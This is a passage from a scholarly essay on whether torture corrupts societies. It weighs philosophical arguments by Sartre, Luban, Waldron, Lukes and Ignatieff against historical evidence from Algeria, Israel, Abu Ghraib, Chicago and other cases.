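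In its constitutive form, the argument holds that a society that tortures is already worse, whatever happens later, just as a man who betrays a friend is disloyal at that moment, whatever he does afterwards. It would apply even to a government that tortured one prisoner, never did so again and obeyed every other law. But the critic of torture must explain what makes such a society worse. The obvious answer is that it does something terrible to the people it tortures, so some philosophers think the corruption argument gives the wrong reason for condemning torture. The critic must also show that the torture is in some sense the society's own act, since a kidnapper's neighbours share his disgrace only if they helped him or did not mind what he did.

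### French writers on Algeria

In June 1957 French paratroopers arrested Henri Alleg, a communist newspaper editor in Algiers, held him for a month and tortured him with electric shocks, water and fire. He smuggled an account out of his internment camp. In his introduction to the American edition, *The Question* (1958), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre summarised the causal argument as "torture makes torturers".

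Sartre used the soldiers Alleg had described to trace how torture corrupted them. Some young ones were shocked at the sight of a victim. Others carried prisoners about but did not yet hurt them. One friendly young man from the north of France congratulated Alleg on his endurance as if he were an athlete, and a few days later Alleg saw him hitting an Arab, his face disfigured by hatred. The specialists in torture were the final stage. Sartre thought that the only difference between the best and the worst of these men was how long they had been doing it.

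This claim holds only if torturing people changes ordinary conscripts, and the army is not simply choosing men who were already cruel. The young man on the staircase is some evidence of such a change, but he is one soldier, and a prisoner saw him only a few times. Sartre also wrote that the gangrene had crossed the sea, citing a rumour that police were using torture in prisons in France itself, though he admitted he did not know whether it was true.

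Most of Sartre's introduction makes a different argument, that a society's tolerance of torture is itself a form of corruption. Sartre recalled that in 1943, when the Gestapo was torturing French people in Paris, only one thing had seemed impossible to him and his friends, that people acting in their name would one day make others scream. By 1958 it had happened, and he wrote that the French now saw their own hideous face in the mirror. He thought nothing distinguished them from the torturers, since they did not protest. Sartre insisted that everyone knew about the torture, from the minister in charge of Algeria to the farmers of the Aveyron, and that fear kept them quiet. Someone who really didn't know could reasonably reject the accusation.

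Sartre also described torture as hatred made into a system, which complicates the claim that torture corrupts a society. He thought the hatred came from colonial rule, in which a rich army fought a poor population that would not talk to it. If so, torture was partly a symptom of colonial rule, and France would still have been a corrupted society if its soldiers had shot their prisoners without torturing them.

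The same difficulty affects the historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet's book on Algeria, *Torture: Cancer of Democracy* (1963). He was less interested in the soldiers than in the judges who overlooked how the police had obtained confessions, the ministers who issued denials, and the newspapers that said little. The comparison with cancer holds only if French courts and ministries were reasonably healthy beforehand and torture, rather than the war or colonial rule in general, damaged them. But French police had tortured suspects in Algeria before the war began. Vidal-Naquet's argument is stronger as an account of what concealment requires, since a government that denies torturing people needs judges and officials who will not investigate it.

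Teitgen, a former member of the Resistance whom the Gestapo had tortured, saw this from inside. In March 1957 he wrote to the minister offering his resignation, because he recognised on prisoners in Algiers the marks of the torture he had suffered. He warned that France was slipping into anonymity and irresponsibility, which could only lead to war crimes. This version of the argument assumes much less than Vidal-Naquet's. It requires only that officials who permit torture prefer not to know who did what to whom, and that nobody then has the authority or the information to stop it.

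### Luban and the torture culture

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the American legal philosopher David Luban tries to explain how people who hate cruelty come to accept torture. He uses "liberal" broadly, for anyone who believes in limited government, human dignity and individual rights, including most American conservatives. He argues that liberals reject torture used for pleasure, to terrorize, to punish or to extract confessions because each is a form of tyranny.

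Liberals can sympathise with interrogational torture because they think governments should use force only for practical purposes, and saving lives is a practical purpose. They can then imagine a decent torturer, who hates what he does and does it only because a bomb is about to explode. Luban calls these ideas the liberal ideology of torture, and the ticking-bomb case combines them.

David Luban thinks the ticking-bomb scenario is a fantasy, because it describes a single decision by people who would never otherwise torture. Governments work through policies, training and directives. To torture effectively, they need somebody to teach interrogators how and help them overcome their revulsion. Luban asks whether universities should offer the course, whether companies should compete to make the equipment, and whether some doctors should specialise in keeping prisoners alive until they talk. A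 government might prefer to keep all this secret, but it would then have the same torturers, accountable only to each other.

Corrigan (2008), in *Hiding Behind the Hypothetical*, argues that a government could not manage without any of this by torturing very rarely, because a reluctant torturer is likely to be an incompetent one. He quotes the psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo, who lists what a state would need to get an answer out of a trained terrorist before a bomb goes off: skilled torturers within reach of every major city, doctors, secret research into new techniques, courts ready to give permission in advance, and no independent monitors. It would need all of them however seldom it used them. This is a good argument against anyone who wants torture to be both rare and reliable. However, the Sydney police who beat the car thief had no school or doctors, and they found the child, so Arrigo's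 argument applies to prisoners who are harder to break than he was.

Luban gives two further reasons why torture would not stay within its limits. The first concerns organisations. In the ticking-bomb case, one conscientious person decides that the emergency is real and then does the torturing, but in a government someone senior makes that decision and someone junior has the prisoner. Superiors also tend to leave the details to their subordinates so that they need not know them. At Abu Ghraib, intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner had a bad night, and left the guards to work out what that meant.

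His other reason is psychological. People judge how bad an act is by comparing it with what they see around them, so guards who have watched others beat a prisoner will see slapping one as less serious. Interrogation is especially risky because even lawful interrogators spend their days deceiving and disorienting people to control them. Luban does not object to the deception, but he thinks that only strict rules, drilled into interrogators during training, keep it from turning into abuse, and that permitting torture in emergencies removes those rules.

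Luban's example of a torture culture is a group of lawyers. In August 2002 Jay Bybee of the Justice Department signed a memorandum advising that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as severe as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or serious loss of bodily function. After the memorandum leaked, the department withdrew it, and in December 2004 it issued a replacement that began by condemning torture. Luban was not reassured, because the new document's examples of torture were still atrocities such as pulling out fingernails, and it left open whether a president could order torture.

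These lawyers are good evidence that a government that wants to use brutal methods will bend its law to permit them. They are weaker evidence that torture spreads by itself, because they gave legal approval for brutal interrogations in advance. American institutions also resisted somewhat. Somebody leaked the memorandum, and lawyers who had served earlier Republican presidents attacked it.

McMahan's test of applying arguments about torture to killing might also show that Luban's explanation proves too much. States train soldiers and police marksmen to kill, whole industries equip them, and armies delegate details down the chain of command as much as any other organisation. Some soldiers do become brutal, yet few people conclude that a society should have no army. Luban's explanation therefore requires torture to be harder to control than other violence. He has some grounds for thinking it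 is, because a marksman usually fires in public at someone who is still dangerous, and an inquiry follows, whereas a torturer works in private on someone who cannot resist.

The British moral philosopher Bob Brecher raised a similar objection to professional torturers in a letter, *Torture is always an evil option* (2004), which Times Higher Education printed in reply to Dershowitz. Brecher writes that someone who faces a terrible choice once should feel guilt, remorse or at least doubt, but that these feelings would be out of place in someone whose job is torture. He adds that if a society treats even vicious people as having lost their personhood, all its members are diminished, directly because they have condoned it and indirectly because more and more of them are under threat. The direct harm consists in condoning the torture, while the indirect harm occurs only if torture spreads from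 terrorists to other people. Brecher expected it to spread quickly, because if it is acceptable to torture one man to prevent mass casualties, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to torture him to save three kidnapped civilians.

### Waldron on the law

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, was shocked that lawyers, of all people, had written such memoranda. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), he says that the main objection to torture should concern the people who suffer it. He then makes a separate objection about the harm to law itself. He calls the ban on torture a legal archetype, meaning a rule that stands for the purpose of a much larger body of law. Law uses force when police arrest people and courts imprison them, but Waldron thinks that modern legal systems are committed to breaking the link between law and brutality, and that the ban on torture symbolizes this commitment.

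The ban on torture helps courts condemn lesser cruelties. In 1952 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Antonio Rochin, a Los Angeles man. On police instructions, a doctor had pumped his stomach to recover two capsules of morphine. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that these methods were too close to the rack and the screw. His comparison worked because everyone agreed that the law forbade the rack. If officials could lawfully use the rack in emergencies, a lawyer could no longer win an argument by showing that some lesser cruelty resembled it.

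This causal argument about legal reasoning succeeds if judges and lawyers rely on the ban when they decide other matters, and if weakening it makes them more tolerant of brutality elsewhere. Waldron knows that no rule is completely safe, since lawyers can reinterpret even the constitutions and treaties that entrench the ban. He cites an English Court of Appeal decision of August 2004, which allowed the government to rely on statements that other countries might have obtained by torture, provided that British agents had no part in the torture. The following year the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected such evidence. A legal system can therefore repair this kind of damage, and Waldron's argument is strongest where the damage lasts.

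He also makes a constitutive claim, that torture is repugnant to law as such, or at least to the spirit of "our law". The stronger version is hard to believe, because European courts tortured suspects for centuries while they enforced contracts and punished theft, and historians readily call what they administered law. The weaker version is plausible, but it applies only to legal systems that are committed to avoiding brutality, so it does not cover a regime whose police routinely torture.

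*Reflections on Waldron's Archetypes* (*Law and Philosophy*, 2011) objects that the ban on torture matters to the law's integrity as an emblem only if brutality is defined broadly, while Waldron defines it narrowly. The objection is serious because few other rules depend on the ban if brutality means little more than torture. If it also includes long solitary confinement and violent arrests, many more rules do, but then the law was already brutal and the ban is a misleading emblem.

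Waldron's argument is about what the law should permit. Osiel (2012) points out in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?* that Waldron concludes torture should never be lawful, while admitting that it might be morally defensible in the most extreme cases. An official who tortures in secret and is later convicted does the archetype little harm, and the conviction may even strengthen it.

### Lukes and the sacredness of persons

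In *Liberal Democratic Torture* (2006), the sociologist Steven Lukes looked beyond the law to the beliefs that hold a modern society together. He drew his argument from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. In 1898 France was divided over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer whom a military court had wrongly convicted of treason. Supporters of the army said that the intellectuals defending him were endangering national unity for the sake of one man's rights. Durkheim replied that the French no longer shared a religion in the old sense, and that the only belief still uniting them was that every individual is sacred. A state that violated a person's rights and went unpunished would therefore weaken that unity.

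Lukes applies this to torture. He fears that it will weaken the "unquestioned and uncalculated assumptions" on which people rely in dealing with each other, such as fair dealing, restraint from cruelty and concern for the vulnerable. He thinks these assumptions have become part of modern institutions, though less thoroughly and securely than Durkheim believed, and that the right not to be tortured is even more basic to them than the right to a fair trial. He does not expect anarchy, and he concedes that liberal democracies can survive even systematic torture, which they tend to prefer to practise abroad.

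As a causal argument, this is difficult to test. It requires that ordinary decency between citizens depends on the belief that persons are sacred, and that state torture erodes that belief. Lukes has already conceded that a society can torture for years without falling apart, so he would need some other sign of moral disintegration, and he does not say how to measure it. People may also believe that their fellow citizens are sacred and foreigners are not, in which case torture abroad could leave relations at home much as they were.

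The same passage contains a better argument, which is constitutive. To treat something as sacred, in Durkheim's sense, is to set it apart and refuse to trade it for other goods. A government that calculates how many lives would justify torturing a prisoner has therefore already stopped treating him as sacred, even if it decides not to torture him. On this view, Bagaric and Clarke's formula would do damage even if no one ever tortured because of it. The argument requires that persons really ought to have this sacred status. Durkheim was describing a belief that people held, and a consequentialist can agree that they held it but think it mistaken.

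Lukes also argues that democracies cannot make torture accountable. Politicians sometimes have to do wrong for a good end, which philosophers call the problem of dirty hands, and democracies have ways of dealing with it. A minister who lies may have to resign, or the public may decide that the lie was worth telling. When secrecy is essential, as it is before a devaluation or a military operation, legislatures can give general permission beforehand, or committees and judges can supervise on the public's behalf. Lukes thinks that none of this works for torture, which is both hidden and violent. Citizens cannot judge what officials hide from them, and if they openly approved of violence against a defenceless person, they would be abandoning the respect for persons that makes their democracy liberal.

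The claim about secrecy is weaker than the claim about violence. Torturers usually hide what they do, but citizens can approve of torture openly. Luban reports a poll of November 2001 in which 32% of Americans favoured torturing terrorism suspects. Torture can also be reviewed afterwards. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings on the CIA, although prosecutors never charged a CIA officer with torture. If a majority voted for torture and a committee supervised it, Lukes could hardly call the practice undemocratic. He could still call it illiberal, but the rest of his argument would then depend on what torture does to the prisoner.

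### Ignatieff on what torture expresses

Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer on human rights, argues that democracies fighting terrorism may have to choose lesser evils, including targeted assassination and pre-emptive war, but he rules out torture. In *The Lesser Evil* (2004), quoted by Lukes, he writes that torture by a state "expresses the state's ultimate view that human beings are expendable". Constitutional government exists to control violence for the sake of dignity and freedom, so a constitutional state that tortures contradicts its own purpose.

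Ignatieff's argument is purely constitutive, since a state can express a view without anybody acting on it later. It also depends on a disputable reading of what torture expresses. An official who tortures a bomber to save a city might say he is expressing how much human lives matter. Ignatieff has to hold that the meaning of an act does not depend only on what the person doing it has in mind. That is reasonable enough, since someone who spits on a grave insults the dead whatever he is thinking. But Ignatieff must then explain why killing does not express the same view as torture. As Luban observes, American bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq did far worse things to people's bodies than American guards did at Abu Ghraib, and governments that order air raids foresee that some civilians will die.

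Ignatieff objects to torture because a prisoner is wholly in the state's power. In *If torture works* (Prospect, 2006), he argues that democracies limit what governments may do to people under their control, and that these limits rule out pain that strips someone of "dignity, identity and even sanity". He sums this up as "we cannot torture, in other words, because of who we are". This argument applies only to societies whose identity includes such limits. A dictatorship could truthfully say that torture is part of its identity, and Ignatieff himself expects some citizens of democracies to define their identity differently and put security first.

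### When torture works

Ignatieff offered this argument because he no longer relied on his earlier claim that lawful questioning works as well as coercion. He came to think that claim could not be the whole truth, and asked why experienced interrogators would use torture so often if it were useless. The inference that torture must therefore work is weak, since doctors bled patients for centuries though it seldom helped them. Still, the question led him to ask what an opponent of torture should say if the interrogators are right. Lukes was also unwilling to avoid the problem by declaring torture ineffective, and he thought the evidence on both sides was anecdotal.

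Human Rights Watch's *Torture Doesn't Work* (2006), a reply to Ignatieff, concedes that torture sometimes makes people reveal information they would otherwise have withheld, but denies that permitting it could make anyone safer. New evidence could overturn that claim about safety, but the corruption argument does not depend on it. Kevin Drum wrote in Mother Jones in 2009 that he did not care whether torture works, because the agreement that it is wrong took centuries to reach and small exceptions would soon undo it.

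On the causal form of the argument, torture that succeeds could even harm a society more than torture that fails. Officials have little reason to repeat a method that fails, but one true answer gives them a reason to torture the next prisoner and to build the schools and secret rooms that Luban describes. On the constitutive form, torture makes a society worse whether or not it works. A critic can therefore grant that the police saved everyone by torturing a guilty bomber who told the truth, and still say that their society is worse for what they did.

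A separate question is whether torture makes a society so much worse that it should be banned even when it could save lives. Ignatieff admits that a ban may lead to deaths, that after an attack those deaths might seem too many to justify his scruple, and that most of his fellow citizens would probably not accept them. Others have been less hesitant. Waldron recalls that in 1949, while European delegates were drafting their convention on human rights, a British member named Cocks proposed declaring that torture was impermissible even to save life or protect the state, and that it would be better for society to perish than to allow it. The other delegates applauded him but left the declaration out of the convention.

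## Evidence that torture spreads and damages institutions

The causal form of the corruption argument predicts that torture will spread and damage institutions. Historians can test this prediction in countries whose files have opened or whose courts have made officials explain themselves. They have mostly studied one country at a time, so their work is better at showing that torture can spread than how often it does.

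### France in Algeria

The historian Fabrice Riceputi, in *Algerian war of independence*, cites official reports that torture was already normal in Algerian police stations before the war. Early in 1955 Jean Mairey, the head of France's national police, raised the matter with the chief prosecutor in Algiers, who replied that he had always lived in the country and would have been the first to know. Mairey reported that the prosecutor backed down as soon as he faced precise questions (quoted in Sylvie Thénault, *Armée et justice en guerre d'Algérie*, 1998).

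The war made torture more common and brought it support from senior commanders. Commanders knew very little about their enemy, the National Liberation Front (FLN), and told every soldier to gather information. Raphaëlle Branche (2014), in *The French military in its last colonial war*, explains that most soldiers were conscripts (1.2 million out of 1.7 million over the whole war), knew little of the local language, and were certain nobody would punish them. In September 1956 the army's chief of staff was still worried about reports of violence. Six months later General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief in Algeria, told his senior officers in a note that every arrested person should undergo an interrogation "as tight as possible". Riceputi reports that Salan marked the note "very secret" and forbade them to circulate it in writing.

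Paratroopers had been torturing prisoners in Algiers since January 1957. General Salan wanted their methods used everywhere because he thought they worked, and this belief led directly to more torture. He wrote that soldiers had used these methods to trace whole networks up to the top.

The army then built an organisation around it, posting intelligence officers to every sector and regiment and setting up special interrogation units, the Operational Protection Detachments, which never had more than 2,000 men. Their director told them that their superiors would judge them by results, and that they should treat any inhabitant as a suspect because everyone knew something about the rebels. Politicians and generals tried a few times to restrain the units, but the units lasted until the end of the war.

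Officers justified this torture with the ticking-bomb argument. *Torture of terrorists?* (Branche, 2007) describes a text that circulated among them in 1957, probably written by an army chaplain and a colonel, which argued that soldiers must make a criminal caught in the act speak to prevent another massacre. Only a tiny minority of the victims were suspected of planting bombs. Soldiers far more often tortured villagers they suspected of feeding, sheltering or merely seeing fighters. They left some prisoners in a cell for a while before torturing them, which makes no sense if a bomb is about to go off. In December 1959 the minister for the armed forces explicitly banned the use of water, electricity and the hoist, but soldiers went on using all of them, and the government never punished a military leader for torture.

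The French war in Algeria is the best-documented case of torture spreading from emergencies to ordinary suspects. It mostly fits David Luban's prediction, but not his claim that a state must train its torturers. Branche found that French soldiers learned on the spot and by swapping tips. They worked in groups under an officer, with one man asking questions, another interpreting and another taking notes. She thinks the group's pressure and protection were enough to explain why ordinary men took part. If she is right, a government can expand torture more easily than Luban supposed.

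Emergency laws of 1955 and 1956 also let military courts try civilians. Thénault counted more than 10,600 people sent before them from 1955 to 1959, excluding 1957, for which the total is missing. An officer remarked in 1960 that military courts were by then trying more civilians than soldiers. No court convicted anyone of torture. A lawyer on an official commission reported in 1957 that, of some 3,000 people the army had arrested, it had brought only 39 before civil prosecutors. One former judge told Thénault that when abuse looked serious he sent the prisoner to a doctor, who found marks of ill-treatment in one to two cases out of three. The judge recorded the findings and continued the prosecution.

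Torture explains only part of this. The army wanted control of the courts because it wanted quick sentences that would set an example, and because it resented a 1928 law that made military magistrates independent of field commanders. It would probably have sought the same powers if its men had never tortured anyone. The judges' silence is more directly connected to torture, because they had to decide what to do about injured prisoners and chose to do nothing.

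Sartre had only heard a rumour when he wrote that the gangrene had crossed the sea. In 1959, according to Time's *The Right to Be Angry*, five young Algerians whom the Paris police had arrested published accounts of their torture, and the police seized the book within a day. The head of the Paris police, Maurice Papon, had previously run the police in the Algerian city of Constantine. La Vie des idées' *New Light on a Colonial Massacre*, a review of Emmanuel Blanchard's history of the Paris police, describes how Papon brought in methods from Algeria and left torture to an auxiliary force of about 400 men, mostly Algerians, who worked in cellars in the Goutte d'Or district.

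On 17 October 1961 the Paris police attacked a demonstration of Algerians. *17 octobre 1961* (Thénault, 2008) reviews a study of the massacre by Jim House and Neil MacMaster, who hold that the police killed more than 120 people. Brunet (2008) writes in *Police Violence in Paris, October 1961* that historians still disagree about the number of dead, but agree that the violence was senseless and that the police made more than 14,000 arrests in two days.

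Blanchard's research suggests that the spread of torture from Algeria only partly explains the abuses of the Paris police. Most ordinary officers had little colonial experience beyond military service, and the force had treated Algerians as undesirables since before the Second World War, much as it treated vagrants and prostitutes. Officers were also angry and afraid, because the FLN killed 47 Paris policemen between January 1958 and the end of 1961, according to France 24. Papon and his special units brought colonial methods to a force that already despised Algerians.

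In *Torture, Slippery Slopes, Intellectual Apologists, and Ticking Bombs*, the Australian writers O'Rourke, Chaudhri and Nyland cite Algeria as evidence that official torture leads to the breakdown of armies, courts and governments. They repeat a psychologist's estimate that 350,000 French veterans still suffered from psychiatric disorders. Some must have tortured, but the estimate covers veterans of a long guerrilla war in general, not only those who tortured. Salan, who had signed the secret note, helped lead a failed coup in April 1961, but he and the other generals rebelled to keep Algeria French.

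The French army recovered considerably. Its disciplinary rules of 1966 required soldiers to respect the laws of war, and a code of 2001 told them not to obey orders that broke those laws. Branche writes that the army never again used torture on the scale it had in Algeria.

### Israel after the Landau Commission

Israel came closer than any other democracy to testing whether a state can permit limited torture and keep it limited. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported that interrogators of the General Security Service had used physical pressure on suspects and lied about it in court for 16 years. The commission condemned the lying but concluded that interrogators could lawfully use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" against suspected terrorists, and set out the limits in a secret appendix. It hoped that interrogators would then have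 no reason to lie.

The limits did not hold. In 1995 a prisoner named Abd al-Samad Harizat died after interrogators shook him violently. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem estimated in 1998 that the service was using methods amounting to torture on about 85% of the at least 1,000 Palestinians it interrogated each year. Very few of those prisoners can have known about a bomb that was about to explode. Interrogators had been using the same methods illegally before 1987, so the permission did not start the practice, but it failed to contain it.

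In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to shake prisoners, force them into painful positions or deprive them of sleep to break them. Individual interrogators could still plead necessity if charged. B'Tselem saw fewer reports of abuse afterwards, but abuse did not stop. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, a campaign group that had brought the case, gathered testimony from September 2001 to April 2003. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it described violence and painful tying as routine. It also objected that prosecutors sent prisoners' complaints to an agent of the security service to investigate. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of Firas Tbeish, a member of Hamas.

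After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, reports of torture became much worse. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Torture as State Policy* (2025) accuses the government of dismantling protections for prisoners that had existed at least nominally. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention, said it was deeply concerned about reports of a "de facto state policy of organized torture" and asked Israel to set up an independent inquiry, according to Arab News' *UN watchdog urges Israel to probe Gaza ‘torture’ claims* (2025). Some newspapers reported that the committee had found such a policy. The BBC corrected its story, *UN panel hears evidence Israel operating 'de facto policy of torture'*, to make clear that the committee had heard evidence of one but had not determined whether it existed. Israel rejects the allegations.

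Israel's experience strongly supports the claim that officials will not keep torture within legal limits. It gives less support to the claim that torture grows on its own, because reports of torture fell after a court ruling and rose during a war.

### From Guantánamo to Abu Ghraib

In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, approved harsher methods for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, including hooding, stress positions and the use of phobias such as a fear of dogs. As MERIP points out, the core of the list was five techniques that British interrogators had used in Northern Ireland. Rumsfeld wrote in the margin that he stood for eight to ten hours a day and asked why prisoners could be made to stand for only four. He withdrew most of his approval six weeks later.

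In the late summer of 2003 Geoffrey Miller, the general in charge of Guantánamo, visited Iraq and advised that guards should help prepare prisoners for interrogation. Within days the American commander in Iraq, Ricardo Sanchez, approved interrogation methods that included stress positions and the use of dogs. That autumn guards at Abu Ghraib photographed themselves tormenting naked prisoners. A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, concluded in 2004 that the Guantánamo methods had "migrated" to Afghanistan and Iraq, where nobody limited or supervised them.

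This is good evidence of spread, because the dates are in the right order, the methods match, and investigators know who carried them from one place to the other. It also shows that a written restriction achieved little, since Rumsfeld had approved the methods only for Guantánamo. The Schlesinger panel nevertheless blamed the worst acts in the photographs on sadistic guards and absent leaders, and noted that those acts had nothing to do with questioning. This is consistent with Darius Rejali's claim in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that torturers always go beyond the approved methods, as reported in a critical review on the World Socialist Web Site (2008).

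### Jon Burge and the return of methods from war

Rejali also argues that soldiers bring torture home when they become policemen. His best-known example is Jon Burge, a Chicago detective commander. Between 1972 and 1991 Burge and the men under him tortured more than a hundred suspects, nearly all of them black. They put plastic bags over the suspects' heads, held guns to them and shocked some of them with a hand-cranked generator. Burge had been a military policeman in Vietnam, where some American soldiers used field telephones to shock prisoners, as French soldiers had in Algeria.

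The resemblance is striking, but Burge denied everything, and nobody has proved that he learned the method in Vietnam. American police also had a history of torture of their own. A national commission found in 1931 that police throughout the United States beat suspects to make them talk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wolfendale (2019), in *The Torture Debate and the Toleration of Torture*, describes torture as embedded in American police, military and intelligence work for decades. A veteran may have introduced a new technique to colleagues who were already willing to use force.

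The damage to other institutions in Chicago is easier to establish. In February 1982 a doctor at the county jail wrote to the head of the police about the injuries of Andrew Wilson, who had shot two policemen dead. The head of the police passed the letter to the county prosecutor, Richard M. Daley, who did not bring charges against the detectives and later became mayor. Prosecutors kept using confessions from Burge's unit, and judges kept admitting them. In 2003 the governor of Illinois pardoned four men on death row because he believed that the police had tortured them into confessing to murders they had not committed. By then the time limit for prosecuting Burge for torture had passed, but in 2010 a federal jury convicted him of lying about it under oath.

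Burge's men tortured suspects mostly to get confessions, so this was not interrogational torture, and it did not begin in an emergency. But the case does support the idea that concealment spreads further than torture does. Few people in Chicago's courts had hurt a suspect, though many had to avoid asking questions for the torture to stay hidden.

Rejali thinks concealment has also shaped the methods of torture. He argues that democracies favour electricity, forced standing and water because these leave few marks for journalists and judges to find. Branche accepts this for France, but adds that torture without scars also isolated victims, who could not show anyone what had happened. On Rejali's account, a free press and independent courts may sometimes change how officials torture without making them stop.

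### Lost skills and damaged torturers

Rejali's other main finding about institutions is that torture drives out ordinary investigative skill. A detective who can beat an answer out of a suspect has less reason to look for witnesses, and younger officers never learn to. The idea goes back at least to the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who recorded an official in India remarking that policemen tortured partly out of laziness, because rubbing pepper into a prisoner's eyes in the shade was more pleasant than looking for evidence in the sun.

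The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with the example of India, where junior investigators often have little training in interviewing and routinely use violence. It also cites John Baldwin's study of hundreds of taped police interviews in Britain. Seumas Miller infers from the study that British detectives were poor questioners in the 1970s, when they used violence against Irish suspects who were later cleared. Both examples fit Rejali's claim, but poor training could equally be why detectives resort to violence.

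Torturers do not always lose their other investigative skills. The French interrogation units checked statements against other sources, and so did the inquisitors whom Ron Hassner studied. Strict procedure and plenty of time seem to have helped them keep these skills, but police stations under pressure to solve crimes usually lack both.

The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros interviewed Greek military policemen who had tortured prisoners under the dictatorship of 1967–74, and found no sign that they had been sadistic or mentally ill beforehand. Their officers had chosen recruits from politically reliable families, then beaten and humiliated them during training. The recruits went on to take food to prisoners, stand guard during torture and finally take part. Sartre noticed much the same progression in Henri Alleg's account of his guards.

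For *Violence Workers* (2002), she, Martha Huggins and Philip Zimbardo interviewed 23 Brazilian policemen, 14 of whom had themselves tortured or killed for the military regime. These men too had seemed ordinary when they joined, and many ended up exhausted and embittered. Both studies are small and rely on former torturers, who had a motive to blame their training. Neither followed a comparable group of men who refused after the same training, so they show that ordinary men can become torturers but not how many would.

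The evidence about American interrogators consists largely of memoirs. Some psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress of people who have done or allowed something that violates their own moral beliefs. Eric Fair, a civilian interrogator in Iraq in 2004, wrote in The Washington Post in 2007 that he still had nightmares about a man he had kept awake through the night. His suffering is real damage, but it differs from the damage Sartre described, because a man tormented by guilt for years has not become indifferent to cruelty.

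### Public tolerance

If torture corrupts a whole society, we would expect its citizens to become more accepting of it. In 1999 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked people in several countries whether soldiers may torture a captured enemy to get important military information, and 66% said no. In 2016, 48% said no and 36% said yes. A Pew Research Center poll in early 2017 found Americans almost equally divided on whether torture could ever be acceptable against terrorism. But Paul Gronke, Rejali and colleagues showed in 2010 that most Americans opposed torture in nearly every poll between 2001 and the end of the Bush administration, the years when the CIA was using it.

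Comparisons between countries complicate the argument just as much. Amnesty International surveyed 21 countries in 2014 and asked whether torture is sometimes necessary and acceptable to protect the public. In India and China, where police torture is a long-standing problem, 74% agreed. Only 12% agreed in Greece and 15% in Argentina, although military governments in both countries tortured people on a large scale within living memory.

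Perhaps torture makes people more tolerant of it only while the state excuses it, and public trials and survivors' testimony make them less tolerant. Greece and Argentina prosecuted some of their torturers. In an essay that Wolfendale discusses, Albie Sachs, whom the South African police tortured under apartheid, doubts that universities in Chile, Argentina or South Africa would hold debates about whether torture can be justified. Wolfendale thinks that such debates in the United States help to weaken the prohibition, though she does not measure their effect on people's opinions.

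### Countries that tortured and stopped

Courts in much of continental Europe could legally torture suspects from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, as John Langbein explains in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977). To convict someone of a serious crime, a judge needed either two eyewitnesses or a confession. If he had strong but lesser evidence, such as one eyewitness, he could order torture. The rules forbade leading questions and required the suspect to repeat his confession later, away from the torture chamber, though a suspect who withdrew it might face more torture.

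These courts were cruel, but they did not collapse. They kept records, heard appeals and became more professional over the same centuries. Torture did spread within them, most disastrously in the witch trials. Many judges decided that witchcraft was too serious and too secret for the usual limits, and they forced suspects to name other witches. England had no such rules of proof. Langbein counted 81 torture warrants issued by its rulers between 1540 and 1640, mostly in cases of treason and other serious crimes, but torture never became part of ordinary criminal procedure there.

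Langbein also disputes the usual view that writers such as Beccaria ended judicial torture. He thinks it declined mainly because judges had already stopped depending on it, once they gained the power to impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence. Prussia abolished judicial torture in 1754, and France stopped using it to obtain confessions in 1780.

In Northern Ireland in 1971, British interrogators subjected 14 men to what officials called the five techniques: hooding, standing against a wall for hours, loud noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink. In March 1972 the prime minister, Edward Heath, told Parliament that interrogators would not use them again. The government kept to that decision even though 1972 became the deadliest year of the conflict. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that the techniques were inhuman and degrading but did not amount to torture.

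Heath's decision did not end all abuse. In 1979 an official inquiry found that some prisoners had suffered injuries in police custody that were not self-inflicted. MERIP notes that British soldiers used the five techniques on prisoners in Basra in 2003. Baha Mousa, a hotel receptionist, died there after soldiers hooded and beat him. A later public inquiry found that the army had largely forgotten the ban. A government can therefore stop a method of torture before its institutions decay, but it has to keep teaching people about the ban.

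In 1978 a royal commission under the judge John Nagle reported on systematic beatings in the prisons of New South Wales, Australia. Nagle described a "regime of terror" at Grafton, where he thought most if not all officers had taken part in illegal assaults. Seumas Miller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Australian police and prisons have since largely eliminated torture or at least greatly reduced it. He attributes such reforms to laws against torture, determined leaders, better training, recorded interviews, cameras in cells and outside inspectors. He gives no figures, but his judgement deserves some weight because he also stresses how hard it is to remove torture from an institution once it is established.

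The reforms in Britain, France and Australia are evidence against the claim that torture starts an irreversible decline. They are consistent with the weaker claim that torture becomes entrenched, since each reform took years or was incomplete.

### Cause and effect

In almost every case, the institution was in poor condition before the torture that supposedly corrupted it. Police in Algeria, interrogators in Israel and detectives in many American cities were already using violence on people who had little power to complain. Branche argues that French torture expressed a colonial order that had treated Algerian lives as worth less for over a century. Seumas Miller looks for causes inside the institutions. Members of large hierarchies tend to go along with existing practices, soldiers and police become used to force, and many people enjoy power over others. These conditions exist before anyone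 is tortured, so perhaps damaged institutions turn to torture, or war and contempt for a minority produce both the damage and the torture.

Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore compared many governments in *What Stops the Torture?* (2010). They found that a government whose agents tortured in one year had a 93% chance of doing so in the next, and that governments rarely stopped while they faced violent opposition. Once the violence ended, those with popular elections and a free press were considerably more likely to stop. The corruption argument predicts this persistence, but torture would also persist if its causes did. The effect of elections and a free press suggests that healthy institutions restrain torture, whereas the corruption argument is that torture damages institutions.

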